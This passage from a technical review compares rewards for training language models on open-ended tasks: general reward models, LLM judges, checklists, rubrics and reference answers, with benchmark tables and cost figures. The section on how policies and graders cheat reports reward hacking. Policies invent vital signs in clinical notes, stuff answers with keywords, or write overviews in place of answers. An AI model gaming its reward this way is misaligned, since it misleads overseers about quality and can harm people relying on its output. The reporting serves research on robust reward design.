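The Princeton gains may still be real. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard correct for length or style, WildBench uses a checklist for each prompt, and the answers didn't lengthen nearly as much. But this generation of reward models has done less well with human voters. In the Chatbot Arena experiment by Frick and colleagues, DPO on a first-generation Skywork 8B model's choices failed to improve a Llama policy. Having people compare the Princeton answers from before and after GRPO on a few hundred prompts would settle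 much of the disagreement.

### Llama-based reward models and Qwen policies

In the PPO runs by Malik and colleagues, a reward model from a different lineage than the policy helped far less than a matched one. This conflicts less than it seems to with the Princeton study, in which the Llama-based Skywork reward model raised the average chat scores of all four Qwen policies by 15 to 19 points.

Bhaskar and colleagues had no matched reward model for comparison, and one based on Qwen might have raised the Qwen policies' scores even more. Their Llama policies had been fine-tuned on Gemini's answers, but the Skywork model's base had not, so the two were less closely matched than the Tülu models in the PPO runs.

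The two studies also measured different things, but this probably explains little of the difference in their results. Language models judged the Princeton chat answers, while most tasks in the PPO runs had checkable answers. However, the Princeton training improved the Qwen policies on some checkable tasks too. It raised the accuracy of all four by 1 to 12 points on 500 hard maths problems and by 5 to 11 points on MMLU-Redux, though three got worse on IFEval.

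PPO's value network, which may fit the policy poorly if it starts as a copy of a mismatched reward model, could explain more, because GRPO has no such network. The Princeton study offers a hint in favour of this, because the team also trained the two base models directly, without any supervised fine-tuning. These are the chat averages without reasoning:

| Base model | Before training | After PPO | After GRPO |
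|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −28.4 | 7.3 | 9.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −19.8 | −22.0 | 23.5 |

With the Llama-based reward model, PPO worked on Llama and failed on Qwen, while GRPO worked on both. A mismatch between the reward model and the policy could explain this if it mainly harmed the value network. But PPO did improve the Qwen policies that had first been fine-tuned with supervision (from 12.0 to 26.5 without reasoning), and a single failed run can have other causes, such as an unsuitable learning rate.

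The Skywork experiments come closest to a direct test of whether the reward model and policy should share a model family, since they used second-generation reward models from both families. The Llama-based reward model beat the Qwen-based one by 2.7 points on the Llama policy and by 2.1 on the Qwen policy. The 0.6-point difference between these leads reflects the benefit of matching, and it is too small to distinguish from chance. The Llama-based model is also twice as large and more accurate, so its general quality probably outweighed any mismatch. A developer who uses GRPO to improve chat therefore has reason to run a short trial before using a reward model from a different family, but little reason to reject a much better one because of the mismatch.

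### Stories

Fiction is a harder test than chat benchmarks, where many requests have partly factual answers. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen policy to continue stories from an outline. One of their rewards was a single-score Bradley-Terry model trained on pairs of stories, and this task-specific training should have been an advantage over a general reward model. It agreed with professional screenwriters on 54.1% of 500 story pairs, barely better than guessing. Versions with 7 and 14 billion parameters reached 51.8% and 53.2%, so making the model larger hardly helped.

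People then compared stories that different policies wrote for 300 new prompts. They preferred a policy trained with a generative reward model in 66.8% of comparisons and the one trained on the single score in 20.9%, and the rest were ties. When both policies were trained with the same improved method, the one that used the generative reward model still won 62.7% of comparisons.

Li, Lei and colleagues didn't compare the policy trained on the single score with its starting model, but the Bradley-Terry formula allows a rough estimate. The policy trained with the generative reward model beat the starting model by 72.4% to 17.5%, a gap of log(72.4/17.5), or 1.42. It beat the policy trained on the single score by 66.8% to 20.9%, a gap of log(66.8/20.9), or 1.16. The difference of 0.26 implies that the policy trained on the single score would beat the starting model in about 56% of comparisons,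 excluding ties. With 300 prompts, this is compatible with no improvement.

The result doesn't apply directly to downloaded reward models, which are trained on different data. But it shows that a single score may capture little when quality depends on plot and character, even if all the training pairs are stories.

### Loss of variety

A policy that maximises a score also tends to repeat its answers. With β at 0.001, the optimal policy would give practically the same answer to a prompt every time, because it would strongly favour an answer that scored even 0.01 points higher than the others. The Princeton runs used this β, but GRPO's rescaling changes the units, and the runs stopped long before reaching that optimum.

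Neither main study measured how much a policy's answers to the same prompt differ. Li and colleagues counted repeated pairs of words within each answer and found slightly fewer after training with GRM-LLaMA-3B (4.2% against 4.7%). This count doesn't measure variety between answers, because a policy could give the same answer every time without repeating word pairs within it.

Cao and colleagues measured variety in their role-playing experiments by grouping responses with similar meanings and counting the groups. In the PPO and GRPO runs, the reward came from a language model prompted to grade each response from 0 to 5, so the result shows what optimising a single score can do, but not the particular effects of a general reward model.

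| Policy | Clusters before training | After PPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 3.28 | 1.54 | 1.98 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4.08 | 1.97 | 2.39 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 3.53 | 1.60 | 1.39 |

All three policies lost 40% to 60% of their clusters within 400 steps. In one published example, the policy plays an emperor and has to say what conduct is immoral. All three sampled answers begin by listing stealing public property and deceiving one's family, and differ only in the third offence and the closing remark.

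Some loss of variety is desirable, because training should remove bad answers. GRPO raised the 3B policy's rating for staying in character from 4.04 to 4.88 out of 5, but its rating for substance fell from 3.11 to 2.51. So the policy didn't simply keep its best answers and drop the rest.

Someone who asks how to descale a kettle needs only one good answer and won't notice the loss of variety. It matters more to a writer who wants five different openings for a story, or to a teacher whose whole class asks the same chatbot for a poem. Benchmarks that grade one answer per prompt can't detect the loss, so a developer has to sample several answers to each prompt before and after training. Rewarding variety separately recovers only part of it. When Cao and colleagues added a diversity reward to their pairwise method, the 3B policy's responses formed 2.27 clusters, compared with 3.28 before training.

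## How judges, checklists and reference answers compare as rewards

Training on a general reward model can leave a policy wordy, repetitive or worse at following precise instructions. Whether a developer should accept these flaws depends on how well the alternatives work and how much they cost. LLM judges, generative reward models, checklists and reference answers can also provide rewards for open-ended tasks, and several studies have compared such alternatives with a general reward model by training the same policy on each.

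### Four other ways to score an answer

An LLM judge receives a question, the policy's answer and an instruction such as "Rate this answer from 0 to 100". The rating varies from run to run, so developers often average several. The instruction is the same for every prompt, so if the question is how to descale a kettle, the judge has to infer what matters in an answer to it.

RIGHTDIFF, the generative reward model from Chen and colleagues, derives its criteria from the differences between two answers. A developer can use its verdicts to label pairs for DPO, or reward each answer by the number of comparisons it wins.

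A checklist, which many papers call a rubric, fixes the criteria before anyone grades the answer. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, every item is a yes-or-no question with a weight of up to 100, and a judge scores how well the answer satisfies it. The kettle checklist might ask whether the answer names a descaling agent (weight 100), says how long to leave it in (80) and tells the reader to rinse (50). If the judge gives these items 90, 100 and 40, the reward is

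$$\frac{100\cdot 90+80\cdot 100+50\cdot 40}{100+80+50}=82.6$$

Where a program can check an item, such as a word limit, the method averages the program's result with the judge's score.

Comparing an answer with a reference can be as crude as counting shared words. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, use a more selective method. A language model picks out the key points of a good answer and a few keywords for each. During training, a program finds those keywords in the policy's answer and looks for the longest sequence that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. It divides the length of that sequence by the number of keywords found in whichever text has more. If the reference has "vinegar, boil, rinse", the scores are:

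| Keywords in the policy's answer | Longest shared sequence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| vinegar, boil, rinse | 3 | 1.00 |
| vinegar, rinse | 2 | 0.67 |
| rinse, boil, vinegar | 1 | 0.33 |
| vinegar, boil, rinse, vinegar, boil, rinse | 3 | 0.50 |

The content reward is the average score over all key points. Short programs, which a language model also writes in advance, compare properties such as length and formatting with the reference. The final reward is the average of the content and style rewards. An answer that recommends citric acid instead of vinegar would lose points, even though citric acid works just as well. Using three references per prompt and taking the best match for each key point reduces this problem.

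### What the checklist study found

To produce checklists for 130,000 requests from real chatbot conversations, Viswanathan and colleagues had four small Qwen models answer each request and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model then list the ways such answers could fail. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote two responses to each request. The 72B model rated them 25 times on every checklist item, and the researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these pairs with DPO.

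For comparison, they also picked the winners with two reward models from 2024, the first-generation Skywork 27B and ArmoRM, and with the same 72B judge without a checklist. IFEval here is the share of prompts on which the response obeys every constraint under strict checking. InFoBench measures the share of requirements met, and FollowBench measures how often a response meets all of them. The last three columns are win rates in general chat.

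| Source of the labels | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Skywork 27B | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 44.8 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 37.6 | 38.1 |
| 72B judge, no checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 28.8 | 33.4 |
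| 72B judge with checklists | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 36.2 | 37.1 |

Checklists were the only source of labels that lowered none of these scores, although the gain on IFEval was negligible. They were clearly better than the reward models for instructions with several requirements. The Skywork model was better for general chat, though length control reduced its lead on AlpacaEval from 8.6 points to 4.4. The study's title therefore overstates its results. The better choice for a developer depends on whether users mostly send detailed specifications or loose requests.

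The judge without a checklist is a useful control because it used the same model and number of ratings. Adding checklists raised the FollowBench score from 70.3 to 75.3. Without the programs that check individual items, the score was 73.8, so most of the gain came from splitting the judgement into specific questions. The largest gain was on constraints about content, such as a request to account for inflation in an interest rate forecast. Responses met these constraints 60.0% of the time before training, 66.4% after training with checklists, and 52.8% after training with the Skywork labels.

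The reward models were nevertheless more accurate on RewardBench, so a developer choosing by that benchmark would have rejected the checklists. Skywork got 89.9% right on the Chat Hard section and 93.0% on Safety, while the checklists got 80.7% and 71.4%.

The advantage of checklists also depended on the starting model. When Viswanathan and colleagues started with the base version of Qwen instead of the instruction-tuned one, DPO with checklists scored 51.7 on FollowBench, while ordinary fine-tuning on chatbot conversations scored 55.8.

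### Why the Princeton study favours a reward model

Bhaskar and colleagues tested the released checklist model on their own set of benchmarks, where it averaged 32.1 across WildBench, AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and creative writing. Their policy, built on the same Qwen model and trained using GRPO with Skywork 8B scores as the reward, averaged 48.3. They conclude that a strong reward model provides a better signal than checklists.

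Most of that gap has other causes. The Princeton policy had first learned from Gemini's answers, it reasoned before answering, and it trained with GRPO on fresh responses. The study's other results make it possible to take these differences away one by one:

| Reward | Algorithm | Reasons first | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklists | DPO | No | 29.8 | 32.1 |
| Skywork 8B | DPO | No | 29.2 | 33.8 |
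| Skywork 8B | GRPO | No | 29.2 | 42.0 |
| Skywork 8B | GRPO | Yes | 33.6 | 48.3 |

With DPO and no reasoning, the policies ended within 2 points of each other. The Skywork labels gave the larger gain, 4.6 points compared with 2.3, which fits their better chat results in the checklist study. But switching from DPO to GRPO raised scores far more than the choice of reward did. Neither study used GRPO to train a policy on checklist scores, so we can't tell from the 16-point gap which reward is better.

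The four benchmarks also don't measure instruction following, which checklists are good at. Like most of the Princeton policies, this one got worse at following instructions during GRPO, with its IFEval score falling from 66.4 to 60.1.

### Reference answers against a current reward model

Many later papers still compare their methods with reward models from 2024, but Jiang, Wang and colleagues used the second-generation Skywork 8B model as a baseline, which led the RewardBench leaderboard at the time. They trained Qwen2.5 policies with GRPO on 10,000 prompts and varied only the reward. In another baseline, GPT-4o-mini graded responses against checklists. The table shows averages over five benchmarks, three for chat and two for following precise instructions.

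| Policy | Before | Skywork 8B, second generation | GPT-4o-mini with checklists | Reference keywords and style | Fine-tuning on the references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base | 9.6 | 28.8 | 28.3 | 31.1 | 26.7 |
| 7B base | 11.6 | 37.3 | 37.2 | 39.8 | 36.3 |
| 3B Instruct | 29.3 | 33.7 | – | 36.4 | – |
| 7B Instruct | 41.0 | 44.5 | – | 46.4 | – |

The reference-based reward did best each time, by 2 to 3 points. For the 7B base policy, about four fifths of that advantage came from the two tests of precise instructions, but for the 7B Instruct policy most of it came from chat. The checklists did no better than the reward model, so a small judge with a checklist may offer no advantage over a current reward model.

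The comparison is not quite even, because the references contain information that the reward model never had. GPT-4o-mini wrote them, and imitating them alone raised the 7B base policy's score from 11.6 to 36.3. When Llama 3 70B wrote the references and keywords instead, the 3B base policy reached only 28.9, practically the same as with the Skywork score. The method's advantage therefore seems to depend on good references, which may be unobtainable for requests that no available model answers well.

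Jiang, Wang and colleagues found that training with reference answers produced responses about as varied as training with a reward model did. They sampled five responses per prompt and measured how much their wording overlapped. The overlap was 24.0 for the reference-based policy and 23.9 for the one trained on the Skywork score.

Simpler reference rewards do worse. Bhaskar and colleagues tested published policies trained on BLEU, a metric that counts the short word sequences an answer shares with a reference. On the same four open-ended benchmarks, these policies averaged 11.6 for Llama and 19.7 for Qwen, compared with 19.3 and 30.3 for policies trained with GRPO on Skywork 8B scores. Both sets of policies were trained from base models without reasoning. The small PrefBERT model described earlier is another reward that uses more of the reference than shared words.

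### Learning to write the criteria

Rubrics can be combined with preference data. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses preference data to train two 8-billion-parameter Qwen models, one to write criteria for a prompt and one to grade a response against them. After a warm-up on labels from GPT-5-mini, training alternates between the two models. The grading model receives a reward when it scores the preferred response higher, and the criteria-writing model receives one when its criteria lead the grading model to do so, with a deduction for long or repetitive criteria.

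Yes-or-no grading produces many ties. For example, two responses that each meet two of three equally weighted criteria get the same score. To break such ties, *RUBRIC-ARROW* scores each criterion as the grader's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false". If the grader assigns "true" a probability of 95% for one response and 60% for the other, the criterion counts 0.9 for the first and 0.2 for the second. Yes-or-no grading tied 29% of InFoBench pairs, and using the probabilities resolved 70% of those ties correctly. Some ties are worth keeping, though, as the two sentences with "dense" showed.

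The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on several rewards:

| Reward | IFEval average | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before GRPO) | 77.3 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 77.9 | 50.5 | 45.6 |
| RM-R1, a generative reward model | 78.4 | 53.2 | 42.7 |
| RUBRIC-ARROW | 80.7 | 50.9 | 49.3 |

These are moderate gains over an outdated reward model, since the Skywork baseline dates from 2024. A second-generation model might have closed the gap. Training with the Skywork score did not harm IFEval performance here, unlike in most of the Princeton runs. Best-of-N results also hint that rubrics work better. On 100 WildBench prompts, the quality of Skywork's picks began to fall beyond 8 candidates, while *RUBRIC-ARROW*'s picks stayed close to the best available. However, the frontier language model that graded quality also used rubrics.

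*RUBRIC-ARROW* and RIGHTDIFF both reuse the DPO baseline figures from the checklist study, so a policy trained on Skywork 27B labels appears in three papers but was trained only once. In the RIGHTDIFF paper, that policy averages 47.1 on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. Policies trained on labels from the 4B and 8B versions of RIGHTDIFF average 47.1 and 48.7, respectively. A 1.6-point lead over a 2024 model is weak evidence of how generative models compare with the best single-score models of 2026.

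### Criteria that tell good answers apart

A checklist is only as useful as its questions. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, compare judges on RubricBench, a set of hard pairs in which superficial features often point to the wrong answer. These are the shares of pairs each method got right:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Skywork 8B, second generation | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.4, no criteria | 61.1% |
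| GPT-5.4, criteria it wrote itself | 60.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, no criteria | 55.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, criteria it wrote itself | 59.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, criteria from a bank learned from preference pairs | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, criteria written by people | 83.1% |

A current reward model matched a much larger judge, and asking that judge to write its own criteria didn't help. Better criteria raised a weaker judge's accuracy by more than 20 points. According to Sun, Li and colleagues, language models tend to write criteria that describe any good answer, such as clarity and completeness, so two decent answers both meet them. They instead built a bank of criteria that separated the chosen response from the rejected one in HelpSteer3, with extra attention to pairs the method still gets wrong. Similarly, in the checklist study, checklists that the 72B model wrote after seeing imperfect answers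 led to a score of 75.3 on FollowBench, compared with 72.8 for those it wrote from the request alone.

Criteria from human experts can fail in the same way. In *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers assessed answers to 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the answers, with instructions to make them excellent, good or intermediate. On some tasks the lawyers scored each answer with a rubric written by other legal experts, and on the rest they picked the better of two answers.

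| | Rubric | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-quality answer came out ahead (50% is chance) | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per assessment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

Answers of different quality got the same score on a given criterion about three quarters of the time.

The result is hard to interpret because the better answers were usually longer. The researchers rewrote some of the weaker answers to make them longer than the better ones, then asked lawyers to compare again. They estimate that about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance is associated with length. If this held for all the comparisons, only about 56% would favour the better answer once the effect of length was removed, hardly more than with the rubrics. However, detail may be part of what makes legal work good.

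This experiment supports using preferences to build a reward, but it doesn't show that downloaded reward models work, because those learned from other people's and other models' preferences on other tasks. The researchers also didn't train a policy on either kind of judgement. A developer with access to experts could reasonably collect comparisons first and then write criteria that explain them.

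### What each reward costs

A reward model needs no preparation, while a checklist or reference answer has to be prepared for each prompt before training starts.

| Reward | Preparation per prompt | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork 8B | None | 8.3% longer training steps |
| GPT-4o-mini with checklists | A checklist | 6.1% longer training steps, plus fees |
| Reference keywords and style | Good answers, keywords and small programs | 0.7% longer training steps, after $21 of preparation |
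| RUBRIC-ARROW, 8B | None | 28 seconds per 100 samples |
| Generative reward models that reason, 7B to 14B | None | 171 to 382 seconds per 100 samples |
| 72B judge with checklists, 25 ratings per item | A checklist | About 10 GPU-seconds per response |

The first three figures come from Jiang, Wang and colleagues, who compared each reward with random numbers when training a 3B policy. Each step took about two minutes. The Skywork model took only ten seconds of that, and writing the responses and updating the policy took nearly all the rest. A reward three times as slow would therefore make each step only about 25% longer, which a developer may accept for better answers. So the speed of a single forward pass is a weaker argument for reward models than the token savings suggest.

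Compute use remains a strong argument against the most compute-intensive judges. Viswanathan and colleagues needed about four days on eight H100 GPUs to grade their responses, and three hours to train the policy. At that rate, grading the 60,000 or so responses in one of the Princeton GRPO runs would take about 175 GPU-hours, or about 60 with three ratings per item instead of 25. In the checklist study, using fewer ratings made little difference on IFEval and InFoBench, but the gains on FollowBench became less consistent.

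### How policies and graders cheat

Changing the reward changes which errors a policy can exploit. Without a checklist, the 72B judge gave 100 points to both the correct Spanish translation and the jumble of languages, which the Skywork 27B model had scored very differently. The program that checked whether the text was in Spanish also passed both. The judge's ratings on the checklist items did separate them, with 95.2 for the translation and 0 for the jumble. LLM judges also give higher scores to longer responses, as many reward models do, and in the clinical notes experiment a policy learned to raise its judge's scores by inventing vital signs.

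Checklists can reward responses that satisfy the items without fulfilling the request. In early experiments, Viswanathan and colleagues found that the policy sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response. They added an item to every checklist, with the maximum weight, asking whether the response addresses the request directly, leaves out unnecessary material and suits the context. This item requires the kind of general quality judgement that checklists were supposed to replace.

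The obvious way to game a reference-based reward is to stuff an answer with keywords. Jiang, Wang and colleagues rewarded the share of reference keywords an answer contained, regardless of order or repetition. The policy wrote extremely long answers, and its benchmark average was 17.8 instead of 31.1. Matching the order and penalising repetition prevented this. But a keyword search still can't distinguish "use vinegar" from "never use vinegar", and a policy trained for longer might learn to exploit such errors.

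A generative reward model can learn shortcuts during its own training, before it is used to train a policy. Chen and colleagues trained a version of RIGHTDIFF that was rewarded only for picking the correct winner. Its accuracy rose from 84.2% to 85.4% on RewardBench but fell from 73.5% to 71.8% on RM-Bench, where style is misleading. The share of correct verdicts that did not rest on the reference evidence rose from 11.5% to 21.6%. The full method also rewards the model for finding the differences in that evidence, which cut the share to 5.1%. A written explanation therefore does not guarantee that a grader has judged on substance, although developers can check it.

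### Combining preferences with verifiable rewards

Most developers want a model that can both write and do maths, so they need more than one reward. The simplest approach is to choose the reward by prompt, using a rule to score maths answers and a reward model to score advice. GRPO makes this easy because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt, which puts scores from a Skywork reward model and 0-or-1 rewards on the same scale.

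In the mixed run, Bhaskar and colleagues alternated between batches of chat and maths prompts. The Llama policy that reasons before answering scored 24.0% on hard maths problems, almost as much as after training on maths alone (24.7%). Its AlpacaEval win rate was 39.0%, compared with 28.5% after maths alone and 52.3% after chat alone. Every run had the same number of steps, so the mixed policy had about half as much chat training as the chat-only policy.

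In a similar test with a 3B policy, Jiang, Wang and colleagues combined 5,000 maths problems with 5,000 open-ended prompts:

| Training prompts | Reward for open-ended prompts | Maths average | Open-ended average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths only | – | 51.9 | 22.6 |
| Half and half | Skywork 8B, second generation | 50.4 | 28.2 |
| Half and half | Reference keywords and style | 51.9 | 30.7 |
| Open-ended only | Reference keywords and style | 49.8 | 31.1 |

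Large developers also choose the reward according to the type of prompt. According to its 2025 report on DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek used rules for reasoning tasks and reward models for general requests in the final stage of reinforcement learning. It used the preference-based reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because the policy exploited it with longer use. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, lists three kinds of reward: rules, a 72B Qwen model that grades answers against a reference, and a single-score model trained on human preferences for prompts without a reference.

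Other developers have moved towards written criteria. For *Kimi K2* (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot AI had the model compare its own responses to open-ended prompts using a set of rubrics, and kept updating this internal judge on tasks with checkable answers. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) uses a generative reward model with separate rubrics for each general prompt, and uses rules to score reasoning and agent tasks. NVIDIA also chose a generative reward model for Nemotron 3 Ultra in 2026. These companies can run large graders and build them for their own policies, so their choices are only a loose guide for a developer with eight GPUs and a downloaded 8B model.
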